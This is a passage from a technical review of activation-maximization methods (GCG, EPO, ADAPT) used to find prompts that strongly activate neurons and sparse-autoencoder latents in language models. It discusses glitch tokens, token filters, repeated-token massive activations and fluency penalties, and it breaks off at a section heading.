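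Direction matters more in models with tied embeddings, such as Gemma. These models use the same vector for a token's input and output, so the input vectors of under-trained tokens also point in similar directions. If the gradient at some position points in that direction, these tokens all rise in the ranking together, and if it points the other way, none of them will appear in the shortlist. Gemma 2B has 3,161 confirmed under-trained tokens, more than enough to fill a shortlist of 512.

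A shortlisted token must still get the best true score to be selected, and erratic behaviour could help it do so. *GlitchMiner* describes an earlier detector, GlitchProber, that distinguishes glitch tokens from normal ones by the activations they cause inside the model. Those activations are different, but not necessarily higher for any particular neuron. But a search keeps the best of many attempts, so tokens whose effects vary widely will be over-represented among those it keeps, even if their average effect is zero. This is an inference from how the search selects prompts, not an experimental result.

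Under-trained tokens can also enter through the random starting prompt. If 1.23% of the vocabulary is under-trained, as in Gemma 2B, a random twelve-token prompt has a 14% chance of containing at least one. Like other irrelevant starting tokens, it may stay until the search ends without contributing to the activation. A fluency penalty makes this less likely because the model gives under-trained tokens very low probabilities.

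### The missing test

Melamed and colleagues suggested that optimized prompts favour rare tokens because these tokens are under-trained. They did not test this, and their own results give some reason to doubt it. They built their small story model's vocabulary from the same stories they trained it on, so the tokenizer and model were not mismatched, yet the optimized prompts still used rarer words. They saw the same preference in Pythia-1.4B, and a larger Pythia model has only 14 confirmed under-trained tokens.

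A simpler explanation is that most entries in any vocabulary are rare, so a search that ignores frequency will mostly return rare tokens. The results do not rule out that some of these tokens also have unusual effects because the model saw them only a few hundred times.

*GlitchMiner* comes closest to showing that a gradient search can seek out glitch tokens, but it searches for tokens the model is uncertain about repeating, and glitch tokens are by definition hard to repeat. Neither Melamed and colleagues nor the papers on glitch tokens described above report a test on neurons or latents. A direct test would run the same search on the same latents twice, once allowing the tokens on Land and Bartolo's list and once excluding them, then compare the activations and count how often the listed tokens determine the score.

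### Special tokens and byte fragments

The researcher applies a filter by removing the banned tokens from the ranking before the search makes its shortlist. The ban also has to cover the random starting prompt and any replacements taken from a language model's predictions.

Special tokens are the first to exclude. They include control tokens, which mark, for example, the start of a text or a user's turn, and placeholders reserved for later use. Jamba, a model from AI21, has 1,542 untrained special tokens. A beginning-of-sequence token in the middle of a prompt could also cause massive activations.

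If special tokens are excluded, the search can no longer find features that respond to the structure of a conversation or the boundary between documents. Filters that recognize special tokens by their brackets can also remove ordinary HTML tags, which have their own tokens in the vocabularies of Gemma and Yi. A latent for web code might respond to exactly these tokens.

The second filter removes fragments of characters. UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, uses one byte for each basic English character and two to four bytes for others. Many vocabularies contain tokens for incomplete byte sequences, which cannot be displayed as text on their own. Single-byte tokens for the values 245 to 255 never occur in valid UTF-8.

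Banning every fragment also bans characters that the tokenizer can encode only as several fragments, such as some emoji and rare Chinese characters. A latent that detects one of these characters would then seem to have no strong trigger.

### The decode and re-encode check

A prompt of valid tokens can still be one that no text produces. The check is to convert the token sequence $t$ to text and back:

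$$\text{encode}(\text{decode}(t)) = t.$$

A search might put the tokens " no" and "body" next to each other, spelling " nobody", which the tokenizer may encode as a single token. If so, the score is for a token sequence that the model never receives when a user types the word, and anyone who pastes the prompt into another tool will measure a different activation.

Land and Bartolo apply the check to single tokens and call those that fail it unreachable. Cohere's Command R had over 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens, all clearly untrained. OLMo had more than 200 unreachable combinations of spaces and line breaks, but many of these had occurred in training, apparently because the tokenizer software had changed, so unreachable tokens are not always under-trained. A filter on single tokens also misses pairs like " no" and "body", because each token passes the check on its own.

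Whole texts often fail the check even without optimization. Yan and Murawaki (2025), in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, sampled 1,000 texts of each length from three models. At 25 tokens, 3.9% of texts from Llama 2 7B and 8.7% from Qwen2.5 7B failed. At 400 tokens, the rates rose to 53.0% and 66.4%. Optimized prompts probably fail more often than sampled texts of the same length, because the search swaps tokens mostly without accounting for how the tokenizer would join them to their neighbours.

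Applying the check at every step can keep the search from reaching useful prompts. To build an emoji out of several fragments, the search has to pass through prompts that contain only part of it, and these all fail the check. Yan and Murawaki similarly found that in ordinary generation, when a new token broke the match, later tokens restored it in 88% of cases for Qwen2.5 7B but only 9% for Llama 2 7B. A researcher can instead let the search continue through invalid prompts and record the best valid one separately. This requires only the tokenizer and no extra forward passes.

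The check hides very little of what a feature does on real text, because any text fed to the model in the usual way passes it. It removes behaviour that someone can trigger only with direct access to the token sequence.

### Tokens flagged as under-trained

Banning Land and Bartolo's confirmed tokens usually does little harm. It removes 20 of Llama 2 7B's 32,000 tokens, and a model is unlikely to have learned a feature for strings that hardly appeared in its training data. But the banned tokens are concentrated in certain kinds of text. They include tabs and carriage returns in GPT-2, are mainly punctuation followed by a carriage return in Mistral's models, and are mostly long non-English words in Llama 2. If a latent responds to code or to a less common language, some of the banned tokens may be close variants of the tokens that activate it.

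The broader list from *GlitchPatch* would be a poor filter because it would remove at least an eighth of most vocabularies, including ordinary word fragments such as "rastructure" that the search may need to complete a word.

*GlitchPatch* suggests an alternative to banning tokens. If the final prompt contains a suspicious token, the researcher can replace it with other tokens that spell the same string and measure the target again. If the activation stays high, the target probably responds to the string. If it drops sharply, the score depended on that particular token. A sharp drop doesn't prove that the token is under-trained, because some neurons respond to a normal token but not to the same string split into smaller tokens. The prompts with replacement tokens will fail the decode and re-encode check, so they are useful only for diagnosis.

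### Non-ASCII text

The strictest common filter allows only ASCII characters, which are the unaccented English letters, digits and basic punctuation. It makes the results easier for an English-speaking researcher to read and removes most byte fragments. It doesn't remove under-trained tokens that are plain ASCII, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint", so it can't replace a list of under-trained tokens to exclude.

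Excluding non-ASCII tokens also hides any feature that responds to Chinese, Arabic or Russian script, or leaves only a weak secondary trigger that the researcher could mistake for the main one. The loss can be noticeable even for English text. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO on a neuron in layer 17 of Pythia-12B that seems to respond to text about television. Seven of the 12 prompts they list contain a trademark symbol, including every prompt with an activation between 2.5 and 3.2. One of these, "Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or", has an activation of 3.03. The prompts with higher activations have no trademark symbol but are far less fluent, with perplexities above 3,500.

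With an ASCII filter, the search could not have returned any of the seven. It might have found equally good prompts without the symbol, and the list doesn't show whether the symbol affects the neuron's activation. Running the search several times with the filter and several times without it would help answer this.

### Banning a particular string

A researcher can also ban a string because it is too obvious an answer. When Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that maximized the model's prediction of a target word, the search often just repeated that word several times. For the word "dog", they therefore rejected every prompt that contained that string in upper or lower case. The search then found "animaux can range from those that can quickly rile your" and prompts that began with "canine". Banning a neuron's main trigger can reveal secondary ones, but the resulting prompts no longer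 show what activates the neuron most.

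## When the search repeats one token

A prompt that repeats one token, like the "Peb Peb Peb Peb" that a greedy search found for a GPT-2 neuron, has four common causes. The target may respond to that token while the researcher reads the score at the end of the prompt. The target may be a word in the model's output, which the search copies into the prompt. The target may detect repetition itself. Finally, the copies may be so uniform that later ones resemble the first position and develop massive activations, as the first position does. Each cause needs a different remedy. For example, a limit on repeats helps if massive activations produce the score, but it keeps the search from finding the right answer if the target detects repetition.

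### When the triggering token has to come last

In the "foo" example from Cardoso and colleagues, a search that can only append tokens returns "foo foo foo" because the score is the latent's activation at the last position. Suppose the latent has an activation of 10 on "foo" alone, 12 on "red foo" and 14 on "the red foo". Starting from "foo", an append-only search can keep its score of 10 by adding another "foo", while any other word reduces it to zero. To build "the red foo" from left to right, it would first have to keep "the" and "the red", but both score zero, so it will discard them in favor of prompts that already end in "foo". A search that can insert tokens before the final "foo" can add "red" and then "the", raising the score to 12 and then 14.

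BEAST, the gradient-free beam search in Cardoso and colleagues' comparison, only adds tokens to the end of the prompt. It also draws them from the model's own predictions, which probably makes the problem worse, because after "foo foo foo" the model is likely to predict another "foo". ADAPT's mid-prompt insertions solve this with little downside. The model predicts the inserted token only from the text before it, so the token may fit badly with what follows, but a bad fit shows up when the search scores the new prompt.

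Another remedy is to score the highest activation at any position, which lets the search add words after "foo" without lowering the score. This brings back the problem of the first position, so the researcher has to mask that position. Scoring the mean encourages repetition, since every extra copy of the trigger raises the total.

Searches that swap tokens in a prompt of fixed length can also return repeats. In EPO runs on the chat version of Gemma 1 2B, one latent fired on the word "quite". Some of its highest-scoring prompts were largely "quite" repeated, while prompts with lower scores and lower perplexity were more readable. Earlier copies may have raised the activation on later ones. The search also drew its replacements from the model's predictions, which favour another "quite" once the word has appeared several times. Appending cannot explain the repeats, because every prompt had 20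 tokens throughout the search.

In such cases the prompt usually names the right token and leaves out the context that would raise the activation further. Dataset examples can warn a researcher to expect this. Cardoso and colleagues calculate a latent's locality from $N$ dataset examples as

$$\text{locality} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\max_i a_i^{(j)}}{\sum_i a_i^{(j)}},$$

where $a_i^{(j)}$ is the activation at token $i$ of example $j$. The result is 1 if the latent fires on a single token in each example. They also measure diversity, which is the number of different tokens that produce the peak activation, ignoring capitals, divided by $N$. If all of a latent's ten examples peak on "quite", its diversity is 0.1. High locality and low diversity identify the latents for which an append-only search is most likely to return a run of copies.

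### When the search copies the word it should predict

Some searches maximize the model's prediction of a chosen word. Thompson and colleagues used the target

$$f(t) = z_g(t) - \max_{i\neq g} z_i(t),$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the raw score that the model gives it as the next token, and $g$ is the chosen word. The target is positive when $g$ is the most likely next token. Repeating the word in the prompt is an easy way to raise it, because models learn that a word which has appeared several times in a row will probably appear again.

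A single copy of a token may be enough to make a result degenerate. Graham and colleagues inspected the results for 20 randomly chosen stories from their task of rewriting one sentence to change the model's next word. EPO and GCG had each inserted the target word into the sentence in 8 of the stories, and EPO-Assist in 2. GPT-4o, which rewrites the prompts in EPO-Assist, does not know the target word, so it may replace an inserted word with something that fits the story. With only 20 stories, the difference could partly be chance.

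The remedy is to ban the word from the prompt. Graham and colleagues suggest discarding every candidate that contains the exact target word or one of a small set of banned tokens. Thompson and colleagues ban the target word even inside other words. This also excludes plurals and compounds, but it can remove a lot of ordinary text when the word is short. Banning "AI", for example, excludes "said", "again" and "brain".

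Banning the repeated word makes the search find a context that leads to it. For "grand", Thompson and colleagues' search returned "Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its", with a logit difference of 3.48 and a perplexity of 115. The model is presumably about to predict "grand opening". The search can still use related words, as it did with "canine" for "dog", and the researcher can ban those too if they are uninformative.

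The same problem can arise with latents, because some fire when the model is about to produce a particular word. Cardoso and colleagues asked people to rate optimized prompts and showed them the three most likely next tokens to help with latents of this kind. If the best prompt for such a latent repeats one word, searching again with that word banned may find the contexts in which the model normally predicts it.

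### When the target detects repetition

Sometimes the search repeats a token because the feature it is maximizing detects repetition. In the same EPO runs on Gemma 1 2B, one latent fired when a token occurred several times, and this pattern was easy to see even in the low-perplexity prompts. Another latent fired on prepositions in contexts similar to earlier ones, a subtler form of repetition. Graham and colleagues also give repetition as an example of what a "global" latent, one that stays active over a long passage, might detect.

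The search needs no remedy here, and the usual ones do harm. A limit on repeats would force it to return a weak secondary trigger. Graham and colleagues set a lower limit on cross-entropy, partly because very low values often come from repeated words, and that limit could reject the best prompts for the same reason.

Individual tokens in these prompts can still be misleading. One of the top prompts for the repetition latent contained the fragment " shenan", which was not repeated. The latent probably makes the model more likely to predict that token, and the search seems to have selected the token for this effect even though the latent does not detect it. To test whether a latent responds to repetition in general, a researcher can replace every copy of the repeated token with a different one and measure the activation again.

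### How a long run comes to resemble the first position

In a long run of identical tokens, the later copies can develop the same massive activations as the first token of a text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced the effect to a two-stage circuit, studied mainly in Llama 2 7B. The first attention layer marks the first token, and a few neurons in an early feed-forward block respond to the mark by adding very large values to that token's vector.

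The marking works because later tokens can attend to other tokens and the first token cannot. In Llama 2's first attention layer, a token's query is nearly perpendicular to its own key, so a later token gives itself little attention and receives mainly the value vectors of the tokens before it (the vectors that a head averages over positions). For the first token, each head returns that token's own value vector. After this layer, the vectors of first tokens and later tokens lie on opposite sides of a plane, and neuron 912 in the first feed-forward block separates them perfectly.

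The marking fails when a token repeats because identical tokens have identical value vectors. A copy in the middle of a run may attend to other copies instead of itself, but it receives the same average as if it had attended only to itself. The model can distinguish it from a first token only by attending to different tokens before the run.

Suppose that $k$ different tokens come before $n$ copies of a token with value vector $v$. If the last copy gives attention weight $\alpha_j$ to token $j$, its output differs from that of a true first token by

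$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,(v_j - v).$$

The copies themselves cancel out. If no value vector is longer than $r$, the length of this difference is at most $2r$ times the total weight on the $k$ other tokens. Yona and colleagues use the fact that a head's attention weights can differ only by a limited factor to obtain the bound

$$\frac{2rk\,e^{\delta}}{n},$$

where $\delta$ depends on the model's weights and not on the length of the run. The difference therefore shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. They extend the proof to all the later layers.

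The number of copies needed depends on how strongly the head prefers the other tokens. The table shows the share of attention that the last copy gives to a single beginning-of-sequence token, first if all tokens have equal weight and then if that token has 100 times the weight of each copy, a factor invented for this example.

| Copies | Share with equal weights | Share with 100 times the weight |
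|---|---|---|
| 11 | 8.3% | 90% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 4,000 | 0.02% | 2.4% |

A head that avoids a token's own key also avoids the keys of its copies, so the right-hand column is closer to what happens in Llama 2. This would explain why Yona and colleagues needed hundreds or thousands of copies to produce the effect:

| Model | Copies needed | Feed-forward block | Amplifying neurons |
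|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 450 | Third | 7003 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | Second | 7890, 10411 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | Second | 198, 2427 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 | Second | 7310, 8572 |

To find these neurons, they ranked neurons by how much each added to the vector of the beginning-of-sequence token. They then set the top candidates to zero and kept those whose removal greatly reduced the norms of repeated tokens. Removing them also reduced the norm of the beginning-of-sequence token, which is good evidence that the two cases share a cause.

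Yona and colleagues found the amplifying neurons in all four models, but they found the first attention layer marking repeated tokens as first tokens only in Llama 2. Even there, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" did not produce the effect. They also found that different heads mark different groups of tokens, and that two different tokens from the same group can both be marked as first tokens. Counting identical tokens is therefore not a reliable way to detect the problem.

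### Why short prompts can be affected

Optimized prompts usually have 10 to 40 tokens, far fewer than the runs in the table above. A run that short is therefore unlikely to cause massive activations in these models if the prompt starts with a beginning-of-sequence token.

If the model runs without that token and the prompt consists entirely of copies, then $k = 0$, and the difference from a true first token is exactly zero for a run of any length. Every copy leaves the first layer with the same vector, so the argument applies again at every later layer. In a prompt of ten copies, the tenth has the same massive activations as the first. Scoring at the last position no longer protects the search, and neither does masking only position 1.

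This reasoning holds only if position information affects just the queries and keys. Rotary encoding, the method in Llama and most recent models, meets this condition because it rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, so copies of a token already differ when they enter the first layer. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token of GPT2-XL keeps its attention sink even when every token is the same, and that swapping the first position's vector with another position's moves the sink to that position. The run of "Peb" in GPT-2 therefore needs a different explanation.

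For rotary models, the same paper proves that the first token stops being a sink in a long run of copies, provided the queries and keys stay within a fixed size. This fits with the copies having equal vectors, since the first one then doesn't stand out. It also makes attention maps a poor test, because attention may not concentrate on any single position even though every position has extreme values. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) also reports that attention patterns change considerably when the input is one repeated token.

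A better test is to print the norm of the residual stream at each copy, at a layer after the amplification. In Llama 2 7B, that means after about layer 2, where *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) finds a sharp rise in the first token's norm. If the norms climb along the run towards the first token's norm, the circuit is probably responsible. If they are extreme from the second copy onwards, the prompt probably has no beginning-of-sequence token.

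Dataset examples need the same check. A corpus passage of 1,024 tokens can contain a long line of dashes or a word repeated hundreds of times. If such a passage becomes a latent's best dataset example because of its massive activations, the activation ratio of every optimized prompt for that latent will be too low.

### Switching off the amplification

Yona and colleagues also designed an intervention that removes the effect from repeated tokens but leaves it on the first. It takes the value of neuron 7890, an amplifying neuron in Llama 2, at the second token, where the neuron should be at its normal level, and copies that value to all later positions. With the intervention, a model that had drifted into unrelated text when asked to repeat the word "company" kept repeating it.

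Yona and colleagues tested versions of the intervention on five benchmarks. Scores for Llama 2 changed by between −0.18 and +0.97 points. Llama 1 lost 1.83 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and changed by at most 0.26 on the others. Mistral lost between 0.48 and 1.11 points on each benchmark. Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible, though Mistral's losses are consistent.

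A researcher could use the intervention to test an optimized prompt. If the target's value falls sharply when the neuron is held at its normal level, the score depended on the amplification. This test works only if the neuron has its normal value at the second token. In a prompt made entirely of copies of one token, with no beginning-of-sequence token, the neuron's value is already raised at the second token, and the intervention would copy that raised value to the rest of the run.

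### Limiting the number of repeats

A simpler precaution is to reject any candidate in which one token appears more than, say, three times. This requires no extra forward passes. The count should ignore capitalization and leading spaces, since "foo", " foo" and "Foo" are often separate tokens and the search could otherwise alternate between them. Punctuation and common words such as "the" need a higher limit.

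A limit on consecutive copies of a token excludes fewer normal texts, but the search can avoid it by placing another token between copies. For massive activations, starting every prompt with a beginning-of-sequence token and a few ordinary words is usually enough, and the search can still repeat tokens if the target really responds to repetition. A limit is more useful when the target is the mean activation, because each extra copy then raises the score without adding information.

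### Telling the causes apart

A researcher can usually identify the cause by changing the number of copies and the repeated token. Suppose a search on a rotary model without a beginning-of-sequence token returns ten copies of "foo", and the latent's activation is 12 at the last position. The researcher then adds a beginning-of-sequence token and a neutral opening, such as "After lunch we talked about", and measures the activation at the last position again with one "foo", ten copies of "foo" and ten copies of "bar". The invented results below show each pattern in its clearest form.

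| Cause of the repetition | Ten "foo" alone | Opening, one "foo" | Opening, ten "foo" | Opening, ten "bar" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The latent responds to "foo" | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| The latent fires when the model expects "foo" | 12 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| The latent detects repetition | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| The copies resemble the first position | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If one "foo" is enough, the other nine are unnecessary, and the next search should insert tokens before it. If only the run of "foo" works, the researcher can ban the word and search for other contexts that lead to it. If a run of "bar" works equally well, the neuron or feature is responding to repetition. If the activation disappears once the opening is present, the norms of the original ten copies should confirm that massive activations produced the score.

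Results will often be mixed. A latent might activate at 7 on one "foo" and at 12 on ten copies if it responds to the word and earlier copies add to the response. Testing intermediate counts, such as two, three and five copies, shows whether the activation levels off early or keeps rising. The researcher should also try several replacement tokens, since a repetition latent may not respond equally to all of them.

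Longer runs also need to be measured at different numbers of copies, because a few opening words lose their influence as the run grows. If the activation is zero at ten copies but appears at several hundred, and the norms rise at the same time, the first-position circuit is again the likely cause. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) uses a related test, placing one different token at various points in a run of identical ones and recording the norms at each layer in Qwen2-7B, Pythia-1B and Llama 2 7B. The same test on an optimized prompt could show how much of the score depends on the run being unbroken.

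## What a fluency penalty suppresses and what it adds

A fluency penalty can remove many strange tokens without a list of what to ban. Under-trained tokens, stray symbols and sudden changes of script are all improbable, so each raises a prompt's self-cross-entropy, which is its average surprise per token. The search then keeps such a token only if it adds enough activation to outweigh the added penalty. But the penalty also favors predictable text, even when it is unrelated to the target, and this produces other artifacts.

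Melamed and colleagues searched for prompts that reproduce another prompt's outputs, testing 100 prompts on Vicuna 7B, an open chat model. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG produced prompts with fewer strange tokens, but GCG without the penalty matched the original prompt's outputs more closely in 70% of cases. Removing about 15,000 tokens that never occurred in an English corpus also reduced special characters, without measurably worsening the results.

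### One neuron's trade-off

Thompson and colleagues show the trade-off most clearly for neurons. They ran EPO once on each of six neurons in Pythia-12B. For neuron 0 in layer 2, the prompt "HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap" has an activation of 2.59 and a perplexity of 82. At the other extreme, "OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent" has an activation of 6.71 and a perplexity of 156,520. The table shows all eight prompts on this neuron's frontier, meaning that no prompt from the run was both more fluent and more activating. The last two columns are calculated from the published activations and perplexities.

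| Part of the prompt | Activation | Perplexity | Nats per token | Best when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| members held a meeting | −0.05 | 42 | 3.75 | above 4.1 |
| organizations. In Chap | 2.54 | 79 | 4.37 | 1.6 to 4.1 |
| agencies. In Chap | 2.59 | 82 | 4.40 | 1.15 to 1.6 |
| agencies". In | 3.93 | 263 | 5.57 | 1.06 to 1.15 |
| organizationsPosted In | 4.71 | 549 | 6.31 | 0.89 to 1.06 |
| discoursing folkspackage | 5.89 | 2,057 | 7.63 | 0.21 to 0.89 |
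| discoursing pleapackage | 6.22 | 9,698 | 9.18 | 0.18 to 0.21 |
| Copyright Sent | 6.71 | 156,520 | 11.96 | below 0.18 |

Moving down one row improves the objective only if the activation rises by more than λ for each extra nat per token. The step from "folkspackage" to "pleapackage" adds 0.33 to the activation and 1.55 nats per token, or about 0.21 per nat, so a search with λ = 0.5 would rank "folkspackage" higher. Further down the table, the same gain in activation requires a larger loss of fluency. The first step adds 2.59 to the activation for 0.62 extra nats, while the last adds 0.49 for 2.78 extra nats and multiplies the perplexity by 16.

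The most fluent prompt does not activate the neuron at all, and the least fluent one is hard to interpret. The word "discoursing" appears in seven of the eight prompts, but it may matter little to the neuron. Thompson and colleagues' substitution test showed that this neuron depends mainly on the tokens near the end. Prompts in an EPO population descend from one another, so "discoursing" may have survived only because replacing it gained nothing.

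Requiring fluent prompts lowers the highest activation found much more for some neurons than for others. Among prompts with a perplexity below 100, the best one reaches 39% of the highest activation found for the layer 2 neuron, 84% for the television neuron in layer 17, and only 6% for a neuron in layer 7. For a neuron in layer 27, changing the last token of "wont get it. I think Jace is the best." from a full stop to "m" raises the activation from −0.11 to 2.27, while the perplexity rises only from 25 to 29. These figures come from one run each, so another run might find better prompts and change them.

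It is unclear whether the search does better than scanning a corpus when prompts must be as fluent as ordinary text. EPO's prompts at about 4 nats per token activated the "example" neuron 1 to 1.5 units more than the dataset examples did. But when Thompson and colleagues searched for alignment with random directions and accepted only prompts below 6 nats, a scan of 100 million tokens found slightly higher alignments than EPO. EPO clearly outperformed the scan on those directions only with less fluent prompts.

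### Ways to choose a point on the frontier

A fixed λ determines how much extra activation makes up for a given loss of fluency, so the fluency of the result depends on the target. A hard limit sets a minimum fluency directly, whatever the target's units, and selects the prompt with the highest activation that meets it. Thompson and colleagues suggest that prompts below 6 nats are reasonably close to ordinary text, because twelve-token passages from the Pile average 3.7 nats with a standard deviation of 1.1. For the layer 2 neuron, a limit of 6 nats selects the prompt with an activation of 3.93, while a limit of 9 selects the one with 5.89.

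Cardoso and colleagues combine the two approaches in ADAPT. They choose a threshold $\tau$ and penalize only the part of the cross-entropy that exceeds it:

$$f(t) - \lambda\,\max(0,\ S(t)-\tau).$$

Below the threshold, making the text more predictable does not reduce the penalty. Suppose λ is 10, which is large enough for an ordinary penalty to dominate the layer 2 neuron's activation. With an ordinary penalty, the search would select "members held a meeting", with an activation of −0.05. With a threshold of 5 nats and the same λ, it would select "agencies. In Chap", with an activation of 2.59.

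ADAPT also increases the penalty during the search. At step $i$, its weight is

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1+\exp\!\big(-s\,(i-i_{\text{mid}})\big)},$$

where $i_{\text{mid}}$ is the step at which the weight rises fastest and $s$ controls how sudden the rise is. Cardoso and colleagues used a maximum of 3 and 25 steps. If $s$ were 0.5 and $i_{\text{mid}}$ were 15, the weight would be 0.02 at step 5, 1.5 at step 15 and 2.98 at step 25.

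Early on, such a search can pass through improbable text, which should make it easier to assemble a word from two tokens. But by the time the penalty takes effect, the search may have settled on a garbled prompt that it cannot make fluent by changing one token at a time. ADAPT returns the surviving prompt with the highest activation, so the penalty affects which prompts survive but not the final choice among them.

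### Text that is too easy to predict

Repeated text has a very low cross-entropy because, after a few copies, a language model assigns high probability to the next one. Suppose that in a prompt of twelve identical tokens, the first three contribute 10, 6 and 2 nats and the other nine contribute 0.1 each. The average is about 1.6 nats per token, compared with 3.7 for an ordinary passage of this length. With λ = 3, a penalty meant to make the text more natural would instead favor the repeated prompt by 6.4 units, before counting the target's activation.

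For this reason, Graham and colleagues accept only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 nats in ContextBench, which corresponds to a perplexity between about 20 and 8,100. They chose the bounds to match human-written text and treat values below 3 as a likely sign of repetition. The upper bound is loose enough that the "folkspackage" prompt would pass if its perplexity under Gemma were the same as under Pythia.

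The lower bound appears to reject a noticeable amount of fluent text. In one of their comparisons, 208 of the 1,011 dataset examples fell outside the range, as did 351 of the 612 prompts written by GPT-4o. Since GPT-4o writes fluently, most of its rejected prompts were probably too predictable rather than too strange. The bound also misses prompts that repeat a word only part of the time, because a few surprising tokens can bring the average back above 3.

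The right bounds also depend on prompt length. The first tokens of a text are usually the hardest to predict because the model has little context, and they make up a larger share of a short prompt. A range that suits ContextBench's 36-token prompts may therefore be too low for 12-token ones.

To check cross-entropy against human judgment, Graham and colleagues had five people rate the fluency of 80 texts from the story task, 20 from each of four methods, on a scale from 0 to 5. The average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with fluency as measured by cross-entropy. This is strong evidence that cross-entropy separates garbled sentences from well-written ones. It is weaker evidence about repetitive text, unless many of the 80 texts were repetitive.

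*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a study of methods for steering a model's output, compares the perplexity of several continuations under OLMo2-13B. A repetitive continuation and a very simple one had the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed continuation that used the word "carrot" to describe a sound had the highest. A rare word raises the perplexity of a short text even when the sentence is grammatical. In activation maximization, the target may respond to exactly such a word, and the fluency penalty then penalizes the text the search is meant to find.

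The result also depends on which model measures the surprise. Thompson and colleagues found that larger models took more compute but produced prompts that people could understand more easily. The measuring model has to share a tokenizer with the model under study so that the search can use gradients from both.

A fluency penalty doesn't protect against massive activations, which also occur on fluent text. The invented latent described earlier scores about 70 at the first position of nearly every prompt. Changing the words hardly affects its activation, so a search with a fluency penalty will mostly make the text more predictable. The final prompt could be a fluent sentence with a very high score and no connection to the latent. Without the penalty, the researcher could at least have seen from the random tokens that something was wrong.

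### Fragments at the start of the prompt

The penalty can also add odd text when the model makes strange predictions at one position. In the EPO runs on the chat version of Gemma 1 2B, the model gave high probabilities to word fragments such as " increa", " secon" and " maneu" directly after the beginning-of-sequence token, so many optimized prompts started with these fragments. Choosing replacement tokens without using the model's predictions did not help, because the penalty still favoured the fragments.

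Suppose the model gives " increa" a probability of 0.2 at the first position (a negative log-probability of 1.6 nats) and gives an ordinary opening word a probability of 0.0001 (9.2 nats). In a 20-token prompt, using the fragment instead of the word lowers the average by 0.38 nats. The researchers used values of λ from 1 to 20, so the fragment's advantage would be between 0.38 and 7.6 units of activation. At the upper end, the fragment could easily score higher than a word that the target responds to.

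The strange predictions probably occur because a chat model's conversations begin with a fixed prefix that marks the user's turn, so its later training gives it little practice at predicting ordinary text straight after the beginning-of-sequence token. The researchers solved the problem by placing that prefix before every prompt. The opening tokens then made sense but were still not very varied.

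The prefix changes the experiment slightly, because the model now processes the prompt as a user's message, and a latent that responds to documents or code might behave differently there. Another solution is to leave the first token out of the cross-entropy, which removes the reward for the fragment but lets the search put any token there. A researcher can detect the problem before the search by printing the model's most likely tokens at the position where the prompt will begin.

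### Why two comparisons of EPO and GCG disagree

Two studies compared EPO with GCG on latents of Gemma 2 2B and got opposite results. Graham and colleagues found that EPO produced a higher activation on 92.4% of latents (95% confidence interval 86% to 97.5%). Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG produced a higher activation on 63.2%. The table shows how their setups differed.

| | Graham and colleagues | Cardoso and colleagues |
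|---|---|---|
| Latents | 102, chosen by hand from layer 15 onwards | 486, sampled from six layers between 3 and 25 |
| Prompt length | 36 tokens | 10 tokens for GCG, 8 to 15 for EPO |
| Score | Highest activation at any position | Activation at the last position |
| Prompts that count | Only those from 3 to 9 nats | All |
| GCG | One prompt per run, three runs | Six independent prompts |
| EPO | Population of eight, three runs | Population of six |

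The cross-entropy range favours EPO, since GCG isn't designed to stay within it. Only 124 of GCG's 306 prompts fell in the range, covering 80 latents, while EPO had 754 acceptable prompts covering 101 latents. The published percentages fit a count of 73 wins and 5 losses for EPO among 79 latents, which suggests that Graham and colleagues compared the methods only on latents where both had an acceptable prompt. If so, latents where GCG had no acceptable prompt did not count as losses for it, but on the latents compared it often had just one or two prompts to EPO's seven or eight.

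The range only partly explains EPO's success. Over all prompts, fluent or not, EPO averaged 3.33 times the best dataset activation, while GCG averaged 2.18 times. GCG's smaller search probably explains much of this gap. GCG worked on one prompt at a time and EPO on eight, so GCG tried an eighth as many candidates per step if both methods made the same number for each prompt.

When they used the mean activation as the score, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of latents, even within the cross-entropy range, which supports this explanation. But this comparison included 2,391 GCG prompts, about 23 per latent, while the first included only three per latent. The reversal could come from the change of score, the larger number of GCG prompts, or both.

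Cardoso and colleagues gave GCG and EPO similar resources, running each on six prompts for 50 steps with 32 candidates at a time. GCG's prompts stayed independent, while EPO's tended to become variations of a single prompt. EPO also spread its six prompts over values of λ from 0.1 to 15, so some of them had much lower activation in exchange for fluency. Cardoso and colleagues included early layers in their sample, where GCG does particularly well, whereas Graham and colleagues left these out.

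A researcher who needs reasonably fluent prompts therefore has good evidence for choosing EPO over a single GCG run. To reach the highest activation, it is better to spend the same computing time on several independent GCG runs. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the penalty, because EPO and GCG also differ in how they keep and discard prompts.

Cardoso and colleagues tested the penalty separately by running GCG with λ set to 0.3, 1, 3 and 9 on the same 50 difficult latents they had used to test GCG's consistency. They wanted to know whether steering the search away from gibberish would help it avoid poor local optima. Instead, higher values of λ led to lower activations across the whole set. They note that this result does not apply directly to ADAPT, because ADAPT leaves the early part of the search almost unpenalized.

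### Whether fluent prompts are easier to interpret

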